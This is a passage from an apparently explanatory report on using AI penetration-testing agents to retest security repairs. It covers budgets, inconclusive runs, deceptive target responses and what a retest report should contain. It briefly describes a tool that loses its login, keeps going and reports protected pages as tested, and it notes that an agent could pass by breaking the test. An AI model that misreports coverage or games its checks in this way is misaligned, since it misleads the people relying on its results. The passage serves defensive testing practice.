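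Iranmanesh and colleagues tested each part's contribution on a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen. When a repair had to block one working attack, the average share of these attacks it stopped rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Attacking the repaired program again added another 3.8 points, which was statistically significant. On attacks that the official fixes had missed, the gains were 5.0 and 15.4 points, and only the second was significant. The comparison slightly understates the first step's gain, because it counts three programs that ended without an accepted repair against that step. The full process cost $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single repair attempt.

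On average, even the full process stopped only 84.7% of the unseen attacks that the official fixes stop. A search that finds no further attack may therefore have missed some, because its budget is limited, as Iranmanesh and colleagues stress.

For a network, it seems reasonable to replay the known route first, then have agents look for variants at the repaired step, and finally let agents choose their own routes from the original starting point. No published trial has tested this sequence on a whole network. The directed runs in *P2Patch* also had advantages that an outside tester may lack, including the source code and a description of the flaw.

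### Failed runs that tested nothing

A retest can fail before it reaches the repaired step. *How Agentic Pentesting Separates Test Failures From Real Security Findings* (Jha, 2026) points out that an expired login, a rate limit, a crashed service and a working security control can all appear in a log as "request failed". (Shubham Jha works at the testing company Strobes and is not the co-author of the attack-graph paper.) In one of Jha's examples, a tool's login expires during the test. The tool carries on as an anonymous visitor and marks the protected pages as tested, so the final report shows no problems even though the tool never tested the access controls.

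Jha sorts the outcomes of an agent's actions into six states: a fault in the environment, a lost login, a broken tool, a mistake by the agent, a block by a security control, and inconclusive. Sending an ordinary request alongside the attack helps tell them apart. If both fail, the target is probably down. If the ordinary request repeatedly succeeds while the attack fails, a security control may be responsible. After a lost login, the agent has to check that it has logged back in as the right user, because using an administrator account would make later tests of access controls meaningless. Jha would call a path "not vulnerable" only if the test ran to the end and the harmful result did not occur. The scheme comes from a vendor, and Jha reports no test of how accurately agents apply it, but the distinctions are still useful.

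*P2Patch* applies a simpler version with three outcomes: reproduced, blocked and inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and broken test software count as inconclusive. If they counted as blocked, an agent could pass by breaking the test. Among commercial products, CodeWall's *Retests* lists "Inconclusive" as a separate result and gives an unreachable target as an example. AWS's page lists no inconclusive result, so it is unclear how the feature would record an unreachable application.

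Counting inconclusive runs as clean can make the evidence that a route is closed look stronger than it is. If two of five clean runs ended in service errors before the agent could attack anything, only three count as evidence. Three runs would miss an open 30% route 34% of the time, twice as often as five would. Such runs are easy to count by mistake, as Erdem's overload errors show, since they first looked like refusals. Dropping these runs is reasonable when the errors have nothing to do with the repair. If the repaired machine causes the errors, the tester needs to find out why before deciding whether to count or drop the runs.

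The target's responses can also mislead the agent. In *ATOBench*, a study of 450 runs, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered some of a target's responses and compared each altered run with one in the unaltered environment. They found that deceptive responses can redirect both the attack and the agent's attempts to verify a flaw, and they warn that a final report reveals little about how the agent handled conflicting evidence. An agent's statement that a flaw is gone therefore needs support from the target's own records.

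### What a retest report should contain

PCI SSC's 2015 guidance suggests a short retest report with a summary, the dates of both tests, the original findings and the new results. The outline omits the number of runs, the budget and the tool version. That was understandable for human testers in 2015, but these details are most of what a reader needs to interpret a clean result from an agent.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released version 0.1.0 of its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, which specifically covers agents, in 2026. Its requirements include controlling changes of model version and disclosing coverage and the rate of missed flaws. The accompanying guide, *Reporting*, recommends repeating every critical or high-severity finding before the report is final, but sets no minimum number of runs for a retest. The standard covers how to govern such tools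 and is not a testing method, and OWASP has no body that certifies compliance.

The table separates what these sources recommend from what follows from the calculations and experiments above:

| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| Dates, original findings and the result for each | Recommended by PCI SSC |
| Tool version and configuration | Recommended by OWASP |
| Areas left untested or partly tested, with reasons | Recommended by OWASP and Jha |
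| Inconclusive tests and their causes | Recommended by Jha |
| Estimated rate of missed flaws | Required by OWASP's standard, for each class of flaw |
| Number of runs before and after the repair, and how many used the route | Inference: without these, nobody can calculate the chance of a miss |
| Time, token and step limits for each run | Inference: agents often get further with larger budgets |
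| Routes attempted, and how often the agent attacked the repaired step | Inference: a run that went elsewhere says little about the repair |
| Whether the replay still worked on an unrepaired copy | Inference from the check in *The History Is the Detector* |

OWASP's rate of missed flaws is close to the $1-q$ in the formula, but it is an average over a whole class of flaws and can be badly wrong for one route. An agent might find 90% of injection flaws and still find a particular one in only 10% of its runs.

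A useful result for the example network might read: "The recorded attack on the link from A to Target succeeded on the unrepaired copy and failed on the repaired one. In 12 runs of up to eight hours each, the agent attacked that link in seven and failed each time. It reached Target through B and C in three runs. Two runs ended in service errors and are inconclusive." The owner could reasonably treat the link from A as repaired against the attacks tried, and would know that Target is still exposed.
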